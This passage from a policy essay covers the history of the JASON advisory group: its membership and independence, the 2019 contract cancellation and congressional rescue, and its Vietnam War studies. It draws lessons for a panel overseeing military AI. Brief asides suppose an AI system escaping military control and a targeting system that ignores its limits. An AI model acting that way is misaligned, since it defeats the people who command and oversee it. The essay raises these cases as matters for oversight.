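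None of this protects JASON's funding. After the Pentagon wrote to MITRE in March 2019 that there would be no follow-on contract, MITRE told Defense One that it was ceasing its support "as instructed by the letter." That was predictable, because MITRE depends on government work. A host that got most of its income from universities or foundations might hold out longer, but it would still need the secure buildings and cleared staff that make a defense contractor convenient.

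### The narrow-club objection

Critics have had several grounds for objecting to JASON's makeup. Several of the founding physicists had been working on nuclear rockets at Los Alamos. The group had no women for 23 years. By 2002 it had about 50 members, of whom 19 were not physicists, including biologists, chemists, engineers and computer experts, according to Dyson and colleagues. About 10 percent were women, and the share was the same in 2011, when it meant three or four people.

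Members usually reply that their standards are high. Of roughly one hundred Jasons over the years, 43 had been elected to the National Academy of Sciences and 11 had won Nobel Prizes, according to Finkbeiner's *The Jasons*. These honors are good evidence of ability, but able theorists can still miss a problem that an aircraft mechanic would notice. The honors are also weak evidence against the charge of narrowness, because established scientists award them to one another too.

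JASON's membership has broadened slowly, usually because sponsors brought new kinds of problems. Because members choose new members, they could decide how fast to broaden the group, and DARPA lost patience with the pace. JASON also tried to keep its membership from aging. In 2002 it was regularly bringing in new scientists, and members became less active senior advisers at 65.

Some officials have also suspected a political slant. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics* quotes Steve Lukasik, a former DARPA director, calling the Jasons "peaceniks," although he said he meant no insult. Antiwar protesters in the Vietnam years complained of the opposite, that the Jasons were helping to build weapons. Attacks from both sides don't prove that a group is neutral. JASON's best defense is that it sticks to technical questions and shows its equations, so a sponsor with a good physicist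 can check the reasoning.

### Access, briefings and company ties

A JASON member who enjoys the work has reasons to want to keep it. Members told Finkbeiner that the summers were like being in graduate school again. They also admire one another, and access to secrets is attractive. Even without a threat, such a member might think that softening a sentence in a report could bring the sponsor back next year.

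Advisers on an appointed panel can come under pressure to keep their opinions to themselves. In 2003 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, disbanded its outside advisory committee. Two members, Raymond Jeanloz and Sidney Drell, had published articles questioning the administration's interest in a nuclear "bunker buster." Jeanloz said in Physics Today's *Disbanding of NNSA Advisory Panel Raises Concerns* that senior staff had complained about members writing opinion pieces, and that some thought advisers should either have no opinion or share the agency's. He wasn't sure whether this had anything to do with the decision, but future advisers could still see that the committee was disbanded after two members had spoken out.

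JASON's members are better placed than that committee was, because the NNSA doesn't appoint them and isn't their only customer. They are also used to delivering bad news. Officials told Finkbeiner that the members were often arrogant and naive but reliably objective, and the arrogance suggests that they don't worry much about being invited back.

The briefings are a harder problem, because the people who run a program may leave things out without meaning to deceive, having stopped worrying about them years ago. Long service helps, since a veteran knows "who's on the chess board," as Joyce put it, and has a better idea of which engineer to ask for. On a physics problem, the Jasons can also calculate for themselves whether a claim is possible. Somebody reviewing the maintenance agent can't do that and would need the raw logs, including those from failed tests, and permission to talk to the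 mechanics.

Company ties are difficult to assess from outside. The tenure requirement keeps out full-time executives, but a professor can consult for a contractor, own its shares or start a company. Russell Hemley, JASON's chair in 2019, told POGO that the group was completely independent and not beholden to defense contractors. He may well have been right, but only he and the vice-chair, Ellen Williams, publicly acknowledged their membership at that time. JASON published no list of members, so outsiders didn't know whose interests to check for ties to the maker of a system under review. Company ties are a more pressing concern in AI, because many of the leading researchers work for AI companies or have money in them.

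### A checklist for judging a body's independence

An outsider usually can't read the secret reports, so the test has to rest on how the body works. These questions would do for a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a scientist who has received an invitation to join:

1. Who can add or remove a member? Ask whether a sponsor has ever proposed someone, and what happened.
2. Where do members get most of their income? Include research grants and shares as well as salaries. Somebody other than the sponsor should hold the disclosures and be able to keep a member out of a particular study.
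3. How much of the budget comes from the largest sponsor, and does anyone else's money pass through that sponsor's contract? JASON's position in 2002 was worse than its list of customers suggested.
4. Which questions has the body refused or rewritten in the past five years? If there are none, either its sponsors are unusually good at asking questions or it can't say no.
5. What happens the day after the main sponsor cancels? Look for a second contract, a reserve, or a host that could keep the security arrangements going for a few months.
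6. Can the panel demand documents and witnesses that the program didn't offer? Ask for an example from a recent study.
7. Who are the members, and how long have they served? If their names must stay secret, a cleared outsider, such as a legislator's staff member, should at least be able to see the list and check its range of fields.
8. May members speak in public on unclassified matters, including against the sponsor's policy?
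9. Has the body given a sponsor seriously unwelcome advice, and did that sponsor come back? One good case is worth more than a page of assurances in the charter.

JASON would do well on the first and last questions and badly on the third, fifth and seventh. A body that does badly on the first deserves the most suspicion, because a sponsor who controls the membership can gradually change the answers to all the others.

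## How the Pentagon cancelled JASON's contract in 2019 and Congress restored it

The Pentagon's research and engineering office took over sponsorship of JASON after the group's 2002 dispute with DARPA and kept it for the next 17 years. In March 2019 the office decided that it needed only one JASON study and declined to renew the contract. Other agencies still wanted studies but could buy them only through that contract.

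### A master contract with one expensive order

MITRE managed JASON under an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, a master agreement that sets the terms for future work without fixing how much the government will buy. Agencies buy work under it by placing task orders, which are in effect small contracts with their own prices. An official told Aftergood (2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*) that any government agency could therefore commission a JASON study by opening another task order.

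One order, for program management, paid for the group's meetings and administration. The next contract, signed in 2021, gives an idea of that order's size. *Defense Award*, a listing by the contract-tracking company Federal Compass, shows 20 orders placed between April 2021 and July 2022. One, for $30.7 million, is almost certainly the program management order, and it seems to have covered nearly five years. The other 19 ranged from about $30,000 to $680,000, and seven cost about $205,000 each.

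On those figures, JASON costs roughly $6 million a year to run before anyone commissions a study. An office that had to cover that cost alone to get one $205,000 study would spend about 30 times as much on administration as on the study, so the arrangement makes sense only if many agencies use it.

### From the March letter to the April deadline

The five-year contract was due to end on March 31, 2019. The Pentagon had started replacing it the previous November, had asked for bids and planned to name a winner in mid-March. On March 28, a contracting officer wrote to MITRE to cancel the competition. Hilton (2019), in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*, explained that the research and engineering office now needed one study instead of several, so a new master contract "does not make economic sense at this time."

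Hilton offered MITRE a single order for a study of electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radar and radio. She expected the work to take place around Washington. The order included only the administration the study needed, and the program management order would not continue. She said the government did not intend to cancel JASON's spring meeting, although its agenda and purpose would change.

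MITRE took the letter as an instruction to stop supporting JASON. NNSA, the Energy Department's weapons agency, had planned three JASON studies for that year, on cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and the aging of plutonium. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reports that the National Science Foundation had also approached the group that month about a study of whether foreign researchers it funded posed security risks. Neither agency had its own contract for paying JASON.

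The cancellation became public on April 9, twelve days after the letter, at a hearing of a House subcommittee that oversees nuclear weapons. Its chair, Tennessee Democrat Jim Cooper, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. Gordon-Hagerty was the head of NNSA, one of JASON's main customers. She knew that the Pentagon had taken some action, but she didn't have the details and had asked her staff to find out more.

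Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb told Defense One that the research office had not terminated its contract with MITRE. This was technically correct, since the contract had reached its end date, but the program management order would expire on April 30 and leave the office with no contract for JASON.

JASON then expected its spring meeting to be its last. Its vice-chair, Ellen Williams, warned that the group might in effect disband soon afterward "under circumstances that will make its recovery unlikely." In remarks to *Science* magazine that appear in Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Independent Science Research Group, the Jasons, Is Set to Disband* (2019), she said that high-level officials had shown an intention to extend the contract by a year, but they had not done so.

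### The nuclear weapons agency steps in

NNSA announced on April 25 that it intended to give MITRE a short contract, without competition, to support JASON from June 1 until January 31, 2020. According to POGO, NNSA explained that a gap in support could harm studies that it and other agencies needed. The offer closely matched the Pentagon's old contract except in length, and JASON had until May 11 to accept.

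That still left a month without money, and National Public Radio reported that it was unclear how MITRE would pay for the group in the meantime. The gap turned out to be longer, because NNSA didn't sign the contract until June 6 and placed the first order, for $8.2 million, on June 25, according to Federal Compass' *Energy Award*. No public account explains who paid for JASON's administration in the eight weeks after April 30.

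JASON did carry out studies that year. In its account of the new legislation, the Federation of American Scientists listed work on pit aging for NNSA, biological threats for the Energy Department and research security for the National Science Foundation.

A bipartisan group of senators and representatives wrote to the acting defense secretary on May 3. They noted that NNSA had stepped in to sustain JASON for the coming year but wanted "an appropriate long-term home" for it, which could be the research office, another Pentagon office or NNSA itself. Aftergood (2019), in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, thought it would be pointless to force JASON on an uninterested research office when NNSA and Congress both wanted to keep the group.

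### What Congress wrote into law

The House put a JASON provision in its version of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The Senate's bill had nothing similar, but the Senate accepted the provision with amendments, and it became section 222 of the act in December 2019. U.S. Congress' *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019) contains the text and the negotiators' explanation.

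Section 222 directs the defense secretary to "seek to engage" JASON's members for continuing advice on scientific and technical questions that bear on national security, including ways of defeating "existential and technologically-amplified threats." The section doesn't define either kind of threat. On an ordinary reading, an AI system that escaped military control could be either or both, so someone proposing a panel on AI alignment can cite the clause as a sign that Congress wants this sort of advice. But the clause doesn't provide money or give JASON a right to examine any program.

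Congress moved responsibility for JASON from the research office to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining equipment. The under secretary had 120 days to seek a contract, grant or other arrangement with JASON. Other national security agencies could commission studies under the arrangement, but they had to pay the full cost, including a proportional share of the overhead. The Pentagon could agree to pay some or all of the overhead.

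The secretary also can't end the arrangement until 180 days after notifying the defense committees and sending them a report. The report must cover four years of JASON's projects and costs, the effect of ending the work, and where the department could get comparable advice and at what price. In 2019 the research office gave MITRE three days' notice and did not publicly offer any such comparison. The secretary must also report to the committees every March on JASON's spending and studies.

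Section 222 required the defense secretary only to "seek to" make an arrangement, which left the Pentagon free to move slowly, and it did. The 120 days ran out in April 2020. An extension in January 2020, worth up to $10.4 million, kept JASON going, and Levinson found that the Energy Department had become its main source of funding.

The Pentagon requested no money for JASON for fiscal year 2021. The House added $3 million for overhead, and the final authorization bill included it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An authorization act only approves spending, and a separate appropriations act has to supply the money. The full $3 million would have covered about half a year of administration.

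The Pentagon asked for bids on December 23, 2020, a year after the law passed. HigherGov's *JASON Recompete* (2020) shows that the Pentagon moved the deadline from January 8 to January 22 and issued a revised request the day before bids closed. MITRE was the only bidder. The Pentagon awarded it the contract on March 31, 2021, one day after the NNSA contract ended and two years after the letter that had canceled the first competition.

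### Why the Pentagon dropped JASON

In 2019 Babb gave the same explanation as the letter, that the research office's needs had changed, it wanted one study, and a one-off purchase made "the most economic sense." This makes sense if the office would otherwise have had to support JASON for a single study. But the office had planned for several studies when it began the competition in November, and it never explained what had changed by March. It also didn't account for the other agencies, whose studies could have helped pay the overhead.

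JASON cost about $7 million a year, a small sum next to the $9 billion increase the Pentagon was requesting for research and engineering. Officials are supposed to close contracts they don't need, even small ones, but the Pentagon's case is weaker because nobody seems to have asked JASON's other customers before cancelling the contract.

The Federation of American Scientists named Mike Griffin, then under secretary for research and engineering, as the official who refused to renew JASON's contract. Aftergood's contact, an official who understood the contract in detail, told him "I do not know the reason," and Griffin's office wouldn't discuss the matter with him.

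Aftergood suspected that the Jasons had been too blunt. He told National Public Radio that they offered "the opposite of cheerleading" and that the department may have tired of paying for it. He also saw a trend, because the Navy had recently abolished its own research advisory committee after 73 years. Both arguments are weak evidence, since JASON had been blunt for six decades and the Navy's decision doesn't show what Griffin was thinking. No document or witness has linked the cancellation to a particular report.

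JASON's chair, Russell Hemley, declined to blame politics and pointed to the group's "remarkable stability" under many administrations. But he was trying to save the group and needed support within the government, so his restraint is weak evidence about whether politics played a part.

Others doubted that JASON mattered as much as its defenders claimed. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, told Defense News that losing access to scientific expertise was a problem, but she also wanted to know who had commissioned JASON's studies, whether the work had been useful and whether policymakers could understand it. A former intelligence official had come across one JASON study in more than a decade and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality." The official saw no hidden motive in the cancellation. One study is a weak basis for judging a group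 that produces a dozen or more a year, most of them classified or restricted. Schulman's questions were reasonable, though, and the Pentagon could have answered them before it canceled the competition.

Most likely, the office that controlled JASON's only contract had lost interest in the group and no longer wanted to run a service for the rest of the government, and its officials either didn't notice or didn't care that other agencies had no alternative. Retaliation is also possible. Either motive would have had the same effect, because no other office had a contract with JASON.

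### The contract in 2026

MITRE still held the contract in the summer of 2026. The award announcement, printed in Defense Daily, gave it a maximum value of about $47 million. By March 2026 the government had committed roughly $46 million of that, an average of about $9 million a year for administration and studies together. HigherGov's listing for the contract, *HQ003421D0010*, also gives a total of $52.3 million, which appears to include orders that agencies have placed but not yet fully funded.

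JASON's administration alone now costs up to $7.0 million a year, the value of a one-year program management order running from March 2026 to the end of February 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). Under the next contract, the contractor must organize at least four meetings a year, arrange members' travel, manage their clearances, prepare study proposals, coordinate final reports and run a secure facility accredited for intelligence material, according to the Pentagon's description of the work in Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). A panel on military AI would need most of this too, plus computers for testing models.

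Public records conflict on which office is in charge. The 2021 announcement names the acquisition and sustainment office, as Congress intended. HigherGov lists both the contract and the 2026 order under the research and engineering office, which dropped JASON. This may be a labeling error, since the funding code in the same records belongs to an older office that the Pentagon split in two in 2018.

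The contract was due to close to new orders after March 31, 2026, but the Pentagon extended the deadline to August 27. In May it asked which organizations might want to manage the group next. According to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, it planned to consider only FFRDCs and university-affiliated research centers, which are university laboratories with long-term Pentagon ties. The notice gave JASON's membership as about 70. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a winner, so it isn't publicly clear whether agencies can order new studies this autumn. JASON is still in a better position than in 2019, because its program management order runs six months past the August date. In 2019 that order had one month left when the contract expired.

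### What would have prevented the crisis

A second master contract, held by another department, would have prevented most of the trouble in 2019. NNSA wanted to help as soon as it understood the problem, but six weeks passed between the public notice and a signed contract. With a contract already in place, NNSA could have ordered program management from MITRE before April 30. A standby contract needn't cost much, since the Pentagon committed no money when it signed the 2021 agreement and paid only as it placed orders. The two departments would have to agree beforehand which of them pays for administration in an emergency, or each would wait for the other.

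Congress chose to return to a single agreement with the Pentagon. Its negotiators wanted the agreement to cover several studies and be open to other agencies, much like JASON's earlier contracts. This is efficient, but it leaves the other agencies as vulnerable as they were in 2019 if the Pentagon loses interest again.

The overhead rule also makes small studies expensive. If a dozen studies shared $6.3 million in administration equally, each would carry about $525,000 in overhead, and a $205,000 study would cost its sponsor around $730,000. The State Department official who once paid $20,000 for a review of the hafnium bomb might not have commissioned it with that overhead added. A new panel that wants small customers, or wants to hear from offices with doubts about another office's program, needs a sponsor to pay its fixed costs separately. Congress could give that money its own budget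 line, as it tried to do with the $3 million, preferably split between two departments.

If the 180-day notice requirement had applied from the March 28, 2019 letter, the notice period would have lasted until September 24, after the summer session, and given Congress time to find another sponsor. But the requirement applies when the secretary decides to "terminate" the arrangement, and the Pentagon insisted that it had terminated nothing. A future secretary could let the contract expire and make the same argument. A law setting up a panel on military AI should treat a decision not to renew as a termination and require notice at least six months before the contract ends.

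## JASON's Vietnam War studies and the protests against its members

Even a panel with secure membership and funding has to decide which work to accept. JASON learned how much this choice matters from three studies of the Vietnam War that its members worked on in 1966 and 1967. One assessed the bombing of North Vietnam, and another assessed proposals to use nuclear weapons there. In the third, scientists designed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors, and this was the advice the Pentagon took.

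### How the studies began

The United States had been bombing North Vietnam since early 1965 in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. Soldiers and supplies still reached the South, many of them along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. Seymour Deitchman of IDA, which then managed JASON, gave the scientists technical support that summer. He writes in *An Insider's Account* that the Jasons were troubled by the seemingly endless bombing and hoped to help the country find a way out.

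Some scientists from Harvard and MIT had separately offered the Pentagon their help, and they joined forces with JASON. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed to a study. His formal request asked about "a fence across the infiltration trails," night-vision devices, defoliation and other techniques, according to *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a pamphlet by antiwar scientists, mostly at Berkeley. The pamphlet contains long extracts from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. By mentioning a fence, McNamara had suggested one of the answers before the scientists started work.

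The combined group had 47 members. Officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House briefed them. The main session took place in an empty dormitory at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

### The bombing study

McNamara received the group's report in early September 1966. The scientists had found that, as of July, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry to destroy, its transport system was primitive but flexible, and most of its weapons came from abroad. More bombing was therefore unlikely to stop the flow of men.

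Some officials also hoped that bombing would weaken North Vietnam's will to fight. The scientists replied that nobody could measure how damage affected that will. They found no firm basis for saying that any feasible level of American effort would achieve the war's stated aims.

Deitchman wrote a short paper on the ground war, in which the United States was trying to kill soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. He pointed out that the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong, their allies in the South, started most of the fights, so they could limit their losses to what new recruits could replace.

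Only McNamara, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and President Johnson's national security adviser received copies of the report. The Pentagon's historians thought it had a powerful, perhaps decisive, influence on McNamara. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary who helped him plan the war, was less impressed. The scientists had told McNaughton that the data on casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether his strategy was working. Deitchman remembered that McNaughton treated this as a failure of the study, because the scientists hadn't proved he had a winning strategy.

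Johnson didn't stop the bombing until 1968. According to Brown and colleagues' summary of their interview with Charles Townes, the physicist who helped to set up JASON, he thought some of the report's statements came from the heart instead of from objective analysis. Townes told them that the summary was full of errors and refused permission to publish it, so it is poor evidence of his views. Later events supported the report's finding. In early 1968, after another year and a half of bombing, communist forces attacked towns and bases across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive.

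### The sensor barrier

The Pentagon's historians wrote that the scientists, having condemned the bombing, were "under some obligation to offer constructive alternatives." They began working on the fence McNamara had mentioned. Deitchman recalled working out the basic scheme in one afternoon with five Jasons, including the physicists Fredrik Zachariasen, George Zweig and Henry Kendall.

The barrier would have one part for people on foot and another for trucks. Aircraft would scatter small mines, called Gravel, over a strip about 100 kilometers long and 5 kilometers deep near the border between North and South Vietnam. Microphones dropped among the mines would pick up the explosions when somebody tried to cross. On the trails already in use, where soldiers could probably clear the mines, a denser pattern of microphones would locate groups of people. Patrol aircraft would monitor the microphones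 day and night and call in strikes with more mines and cluster bombs. The truck barrier, farther west, would have a microphone every mile or so along the roads.

The scientists estimated that the system, which had not been built, would need 20 million Gravel mines, 10,000 cluster bombs, 1,600 sensors and 500 strike flights each month. It might also need 25 million "button bomblets," tiny explosives that would make a noise when someone stepped on them. They put the cost at about $800 million a year, most of it for the mines and cluster bombs.

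The scientists warned that the North Vietnamese would learn to sweep the mines, fool the sensors and shelter from the strikes. If the barrier worked, the North Vietnamese could go around it by sea or through Cambodia. The scientists expected a continuing "battle of the barrier" in which each side kept adapting, and they thought it would be hard to tell whether the barrier was working. Deitchman wrote that they told McNamara it had about a one-in-twenty chance of success. McNamara liked it enough to take the risk.

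The Pentagon set up an office to build it and gave the office a vague name, the Defense Communications Planning Group. By late 1967 the truck barrier was operating in Laos as Igloo White. Jets dropped acoustic and seismic sensors, a patrol aircraft relayed the signals to a computer center in Thailand, and analysts there used the results to plan air strikes on targets that the pilots usually did not see.

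Brown and colleagues found that the sensor system had added to the bombing it was meant to replace. American ground troops also began using the sensors. General Westmoreland, by then the army's chief of staff, said in 1969 that the army was "on the threshold of an entirely new battlefield concept." John Foster, head of the Pentagon's research office, told senators that the sensors would be useful in Europe too.

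In 1970 the office that ran the program was preparing to close because it had shown that the system could work. Some of its scientific advisers persuaded Foster to keep it open, and it began adapting sensors for use worldwide. When a congressman asked who the advisers were, the office's director named six. Three of them, Richard Garwin, David Caldwell and Harold Lewis, were on a published list of Jasons, and Lewis chaired JASON at the time. By then, Jasons were helping to extend the use of a weapon that the group had proposed as a way to wind down the Vietnam War.

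The barrier's achievements are harder to establish. Foster testified in 1969 that no enemy force had successfully come through a sensor field, but he was defending his own program. Deitchman credited the sensors with helping to end the siege of Khe Sanh, a Marine base, in 1968. However, North Vietnam used tanks and other heavy equipment in its 1972 offensive inside the South, so the system hadn't closed the supply routes. The sensors couldn't distinguish soldiers from villagers, and aircraft bombed whatever set them off, but there is no reliable count of the civilians the system killed.

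Freeman Dyson, a physicist and long-serving Jason, denied that the barrier was JASON's work. In Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, recorded in 1998, he attributed it to "JASON East," a higher-level group in Massachusetts that borrowed JASON's administration. But in 1972 Marvin Goldberger, who chaired JASON's steering committee until 1966, told Brown and colleagues that the barrier was the part the true Jason group had worked on in Santa Barbara. Deitchman's account agrees with Goldberger's. Goldberger and Deitchman were closer to the work than Dyson was, so JASON bears a large share of the responsibility.

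### The nuclear weapons study

Dyson's contribution began at a party in the spring of 1966. In *What is JASON?*, Dyson (2003) recalled hearing a senior officer with access to Johnson say it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to ..." to keep the other side guessing. Dyson couldn't tell whether the officer was joking. In his 1998 interview, he identified the officer as General Maxwell Taylor, Johnson's military adviser. Deitchman had often heard military planners say that a few nuclear weapons could permanently close the mountain passes into Laos.

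Dyson and three other Jasons, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, decided to study what would happen if tactical nuclear weapons were used in Southeast Asia. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, paid for JASON's studies as a block, so the four could take up a question that no office had formally asked. They spent three man-months on it and finished their report in March 1967. They considered only tactical nuclear weapons, those used against military targets on the battlefield, and deliberately left out moral and political judgments as far as they could. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) based its argument on the targets each side would have.

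American forces would have few good targets for nuclear weapons. In war games, an average nuclear strike had caused about 100 enemy casualties, but only against troops fighting a large conventional battle. The Viet Cong and North Vietnamese moved in small groups under trees, and a bigger bomb would not make them easier to find. In one army exercise, a reconnaissance aircraft made eight flights over a set of targets, including an infantry company and a missile site, and found none of them. The games also lasted only a few days, and the study predicted that any of them would end in stalemate if the players continued long enough.

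Bridges, missile sites and airfields were better targets. Nuclear weapons could quickly have disabled North Vietnam's ten working airfields. But each weapon would replace only about 12 conventional bombing flights, so replacing Rolling Thunder would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.

The authors also considered blocking the trails by blowing down forests. Several hundred weapons could do this, but "a tree can only be blown down once," and the fallen trunks would then shelter the men clearing a path. They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, so 50,000 men could cut more than 2,800 miles in a month. The trails would therefore be closed for weeks or months, which wouldn't decide a war that might last years.

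American forces were much easier to hit because they were concentrated at 14 bases. These contained about 70 target areas, each roughly two miles across and full of troops, aircraft or supplies. If guerrillas could fire about 100 10-kiloton weapons from just outside the bases in a coordinated attack, American fighting power in Vietnam would be "essentially annihilated." Even a single explosion at each of three bases might kill 5,000 Americans. Splitting a large base into ten smaller ones with the same total area would triple the length of the perimeter to defend. Blast shelters were affordable, but building them would tell the enemy that the Americans expected nuclear war.

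This half of the argument depended on the Soviet Union supplying the weapons, since China had too few for more than sporadic attacks. The authors admitted they couldn't predict whether it would do so, because fear of general war might deter Moscow from responding at all. Their finding that nuclear weapons would gain the United States little didn't depend on the Soviet response.

They also argued that if guerrillas in Vietnam used nuclear weapons successfully, insurgents elsewhere would try to get them, and they listed the Panama Canal, Venezuela's oil pipelines and Tel Aviv as possible targets. They thought allies would condemn American first use and that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. They wrote that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic."

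Weinberg later admitted that the conclusions were much what the four had expected. He said he wouldn't have helped write the report if he had expected different conclusions, for ethical reasons that they left out of it. A sponsor could fairly ask whether such a study is neutral. The four's best answer is that they listed the targets against which nuclear weapons would work and identified which of their claims were guesses.

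### Whether the nuclear study changed policy

Deitchman gave the best-known evidence that the study had an effect. He returned to a Pentagon job in the fall of 1966 and heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He inferred that McNamara had stopped it after the study, and POGO repeated his remark in 2019 while defending JASON. Gordon MacDonald, a senior IDA official at the time, went further in 1998, saying the report had a major effect on Johnson and McNamara.

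The other evidence doesn't support them. Deitchman couldn't remember anyone discussing nuclear weapons at the meeting where McNamara questioned the scientists. Harold Brown, who was head of Pentagon research until about that time, didn't recall a briefing on the study. Harold Lewis said it was no big deal. In 1998 Dyson himself said, "whether it had any effect I don't know."

Nuclear planning also continued. On February 1, 1968, during the siege of Khe Sanh, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked the Pacific commander to have his planners look at tactical nuclear options in case they proved necessary. According to the website 19FortyFive, Johnson quickly canceled that planning, code-named Fracture Jaw, when he found out about it. No account shows that he had the JASON study in mind. Its four authors had written that most military experts already thought nuclear weapons would bring no advantage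 that would outweigh the political damage. The study most likely gave officials who already opposed nuclear use some calculations to support them. That was worth three man-months of work, but it isn't a case of advisers changing a president's mind.

### Exposure and protests

Few people outside the government had heard of JASON before 1970. That year a student antiwar group published the minutes of a 1967 JASON seminar on fighting guerrillas. At the seminar, Murray Gell-Mann, a leading particle physicist, asked whether researchers could find out how "increasing police density or ear cutting" affected the attitudes of villagers. Another group published a list of JASON's members. In 1971 the *New York Times* published parts of the Pentagon Papers, and the public learned that JASON had designed the barrier.

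Five members of Columbia University's physics faculty were Jasons. In the spring of 1972 a group called Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action picketed the physics building and some of the professors' homes. On April 24 its members, joined by Columbia students and professors from twenty colleges and universities, began a four-day occupation of the building. In Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation*, the protesters called the occupation a nonviolent act of civil disobedience.

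Protesters also confronted Jasons in Europe that summer. Gell-Mann went to Paris to lecture on elementary particles, but his audience asked about his work for the Pentagon. He replied, "I am not free to answer," and young French scientists chased him out of the building. At a summer school in Corsica, Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, refused to denounce JASON but offered to discuss it after his first lecture. When he asked those who wanted the lecture to stand, only about five students rose, and the director closed the school. In Trieste, about 300 people denounced five Jasons as war criminals, and Eugene Wigner told them he was flattered.

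American physicists were more reluctant to criticize. About sixty scientists at a meeting in Varenna, Italy, signed a statement condemning colleagues who had helped wage the war. When organizers took it to a physics conference in the United States with more than 700 participants, only 21 signed, most of them Europeans.

Some opponents of JASON went beyond protest. Lewis refused to confirm the list of members because one scientist's family had received anonymous calls threatening the children's lives. Someone burned down MacDonald's garage. Because the title of the nuclear study became public while its contents stayed secret, Dyson's friends in France and Italy thought he was planning a nuclear war. The study remained classified until 2002, and Kucia, in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, reported its public release the following March.

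### The protesters' argument and the members' replies

Brown and colleagues interviewed several Jasons before publishing their pamphlet in December 1972. They accepted that many members opposed the war and that some had said so publicly. But they argued that good intentions made no difference, because the government decided how to use the work and secrecy kept other scientists and voters from objecting in time. In their view, an adviser who said he would consult his conscience was claiming the right to decide alone on work that could kill people in other countries.

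The protesters also thought that inside advisers could criticize only the means of a war. The Jasons had advised against bombing the North because it wasn't working, but had not argued that killing Vietnamese people was wrong. Garwin had publicly opposed the Pentagon's plans for missile defense and kept his government posts. The protesters concluded that officials tolerated his dissent because they valued his secret work. They wanted the Jasons to stop working for the Pentagon and to reveal what they knew.

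This argument fits the barrier closely. It fits the nuclear study much less well, because four people with access to secret war games used them to argue against nuclear war. Brown and colleagues couldn't have known that, since the study was still secret. But they had to deal with the bombing study, and they dismissed it too easily. An official who has no moral objection to a bombing campaign may still end it if someone shows him it is useless.

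Goldberger told his interviewers that by 1966 he thought the American role in the war was completely immoral. He had supported the barrier as a serious attempt to end the war, because it could replace the bombing, reduce civilian deaths and perhaps let the fighting peter out. He also thought the country needed impartial scientists to counter absurd military proposals. When they asked why JASON hadn't stopped the United States from putting several warheads on each missile, he called its advice "a one percent effect." But if Jasons had so little influence, they couldn't claim much credit for preventing harm.

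Drell said that the government needed critics both inside and outside. Dyson similarly concluded from his work for Britain's Bomber Command in the Second World War that the worse the government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. He respected the Jasons who resigned, including the astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter, who objected to any association with the government at that time.

Few members expressed regret. Donald Glaser, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics and worked on the bombing study, came closest. He called the experience a con job in which "they used us technically but didn't listen to us." He took no further part in JASON after 1966, but kept his security clearance in case he wanted to return to government work. He objected that Johnson had ignored the advice, but still thought it right to help the military do its legitimate work well. According to the pamphlet, Goldberger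 explained his reasons for the barrier without apologizing for it. Dyson felt good about the nuclear study.

### Judging a proposal and inventing a weapon

When the Jasons judged a proposal, the worst outcome for them was usually that officials ignored them, as when the bombing continued just as it would have without their study. They lost control of a system they invented, however, as soon as McNamara approved it. They had meant it to replace the bombing in that one war, but the Pentagon used it alongside the bombing and then looked for other places to deploy it. Their accurate warnings didn't help, because McNamara knew the odds and wanted something new to try.

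Advisers who judge a program can easily end up designing its replacement. When they report that a program has failed, they will be asked what to do instead, and it's uncomfortable to have no answer. In 1966 the Jasons could have stopped at their finding, set out what any alternative would have to achieve, or designed one. They designed one, partly because they wanted the bombing to end. A sponsor with a bad program is very likely to accept an alternative from the people who have just criticized it.

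Judging weapons can also do harm. Dyson and his colleagues described in detail how guerrillas might smuggle a bomb into two American bases, which was useful to the defenders and would have been useful to an attacker. A reviewer who finds the faults in a weapon also helps its makers fix them. This is a serious problem for a panel on military AI. If the panel finds that a targeting system sometimes ignores its limits and the contractor fixes the fault, the system becomes safer, but commanders will probably use it more often. Members should decide whether they object to the system's purpose before they accept the study, and some AI researchers will decline because they do.

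A sensible rule for such a panel would be to accept requests to judge a system but vote separately on requests to design one. Designing a test or a monitor is often worthwhile, because it is difficult to judge an AI system without one. But if the panel designed the system itself, it would be judging its own work.

If the panel agrees to design a system, the tasking should name what the system is meant to replace and set a date for other people to review the results. McNamara might have ignored such conditions too, but when the sensors went into service in 1967 and the bombing continued, the Jasons would have had a written agreement to hold him to.

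## JASON's 1979 warning on carbon dioxide and climate

JASON's first climate study, like its 1967 study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, began with the members' own curiosity. The group, mostly physicists, warned the government about a large, slow danger in a field where other scientists knew more. The study's central calculation has held up well, but the government responded by commissioning more studies.

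### Who wrote the report

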